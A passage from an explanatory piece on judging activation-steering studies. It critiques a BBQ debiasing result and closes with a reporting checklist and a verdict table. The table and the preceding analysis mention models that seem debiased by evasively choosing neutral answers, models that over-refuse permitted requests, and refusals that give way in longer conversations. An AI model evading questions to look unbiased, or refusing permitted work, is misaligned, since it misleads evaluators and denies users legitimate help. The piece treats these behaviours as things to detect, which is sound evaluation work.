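The abstract says steering beat prompting and the self-checking method in all cases, but both beat steering on religion. Age contributes more to the average gain than any other category, and without it the average would be 10.8 points.

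The study pools ambiguous and disambiguated questions, and it doesn't report how often the model chose the neutral option or which group it favored when it didn't. In its example of successful steering, the model was asked which of two men was driving a speeding car, and its answer changed from "David Li" to "Can't answer". The new answer is right, but it doesn't show that the model no longer associates the offence with one of the men.

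The accuracy figures rule out indiscriminate evasion, where steering makes the model answer neutrally regardless of the question. Suppose the two kinds of question are equally common and the model starts with 44% accuracy on the ambiguous ones and 60% on the others, which gives the reported average of about 52%. If steering turned half of the non-neutral answers to each kind neutral, accuracy would rise by 28 points on the ambiguous questions and fall by 30 on the others. Overall accuracy would fall by about one point, so steering must have been more selective to produce the gain.

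Steering didn't necessarily make the model better at recognizing missing evidence. Suppose the model initially gives neutral answers to 5% of the disambiguated questions, and steering multiplies the odds of a neutral answer by ten on every question. Neutral answers would rise from 44% to 89% where they are correct and from 5% to 34% where they are wrong. If the new neutral answers replaced right and wrong answers in proportion, accuracy on the disambiguated questions would fall from 60% to 41%, but overall accuracy would rise by 13 points, almost exactly the reported average. A general push toward the neutral option could therefore produce the reported result without changing the model's preferences.

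The other two tests, which lack a neutral option, give mixed evidence about preference. On StereoSet, the average gain was only about one point, and the score for religion fell by four. On CLEAR-Bias, the share of non-stereotyped answers rose from about 68% to 77%. But a balanced model would choose the non-stereotyped answer 50% of the time when a question offers one answer of each kind and no evidence for either. The rise could mean that the model now chooses the non-stereotyped answer even more often, or that it refuses more often and its refusals count as non-stereotyped.

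The results support the claim that the vectors improved accuracy on BBQ with a modest loss of general knowledge, but they don't establish that the vectors reduced bias in the sense of conditional preference. Siddique and colleagues tested 600 questions per category, and they could largely settle this without running the model again by counting the neutral answers on each kind of question and calculating the signed lean among the rest. They would need a new run with the neutral option removed to learn which group the model favors on the questions where its answer became neutral.

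### What to report and how to judge it

An evaluation of any of these interventions should report:

- the number of midpoint answers, "unknown" answers, refusals, hedges and unreadable replies, each counted separately
- the answer rate and accuracy before and after the intervention, separately for questions where a neutral answer is correct and where it is wrong
- for abstention, the unsteered model's risk at the same coverage
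- for refusal, results on forbidden and permitted requests, including reworded ones and longer conversations
- for debiasing, the conditional preference with the number of answers behind it, and the forced choices on questions that became neutral
- at least one task without a neutral option that resembles the intended use
- general ability after steering, the effect of a random vector of the same length, and how the developer chose the steering strength

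The table gives the verdict that each pattern of results allows.

| Aim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Risk is lower than the unsteered model's at the same coverage | The model has become better at choosing when to answer |
| Abstention | Risk is the same as the unsteered model's at the same coverage | The model is more cautious but no better at choosing |
| Abstention | Coverage falls and risk stays at its original level | The model abstains indiscriminately |
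| Refusal | The model declines forbidden requests and fulfils permitted ones, even after rewording | Success, even if the ability remains |
| Refusal | The model declines more requests of both kinds | Over-refusal |
| Refusal | The model declines single requests but gives in during longer conversations | The refusal is fragile |
| Debiasing | The answer rate falls, but conditional preference and forced choices stay the same | Evasion where the model could answer correctly or the topic is a matter of opinion, and justified caution where evidence is missing |
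| Debiasing | Conditional preference and forced choices become balanced, and ability is intact | The measured bias has fallen |
| Debiasing | Choices become balanced, but accuracy on unrelated questions falls sharply | Damage may explain the result |
| Debiasing | Only overall accuracy or a bias score improves | Not enough evidence to tell |
| Political neutrality | Direct answers are neutral, but summaries or ratings still favor the old side | The model is neutral only when asked directly |
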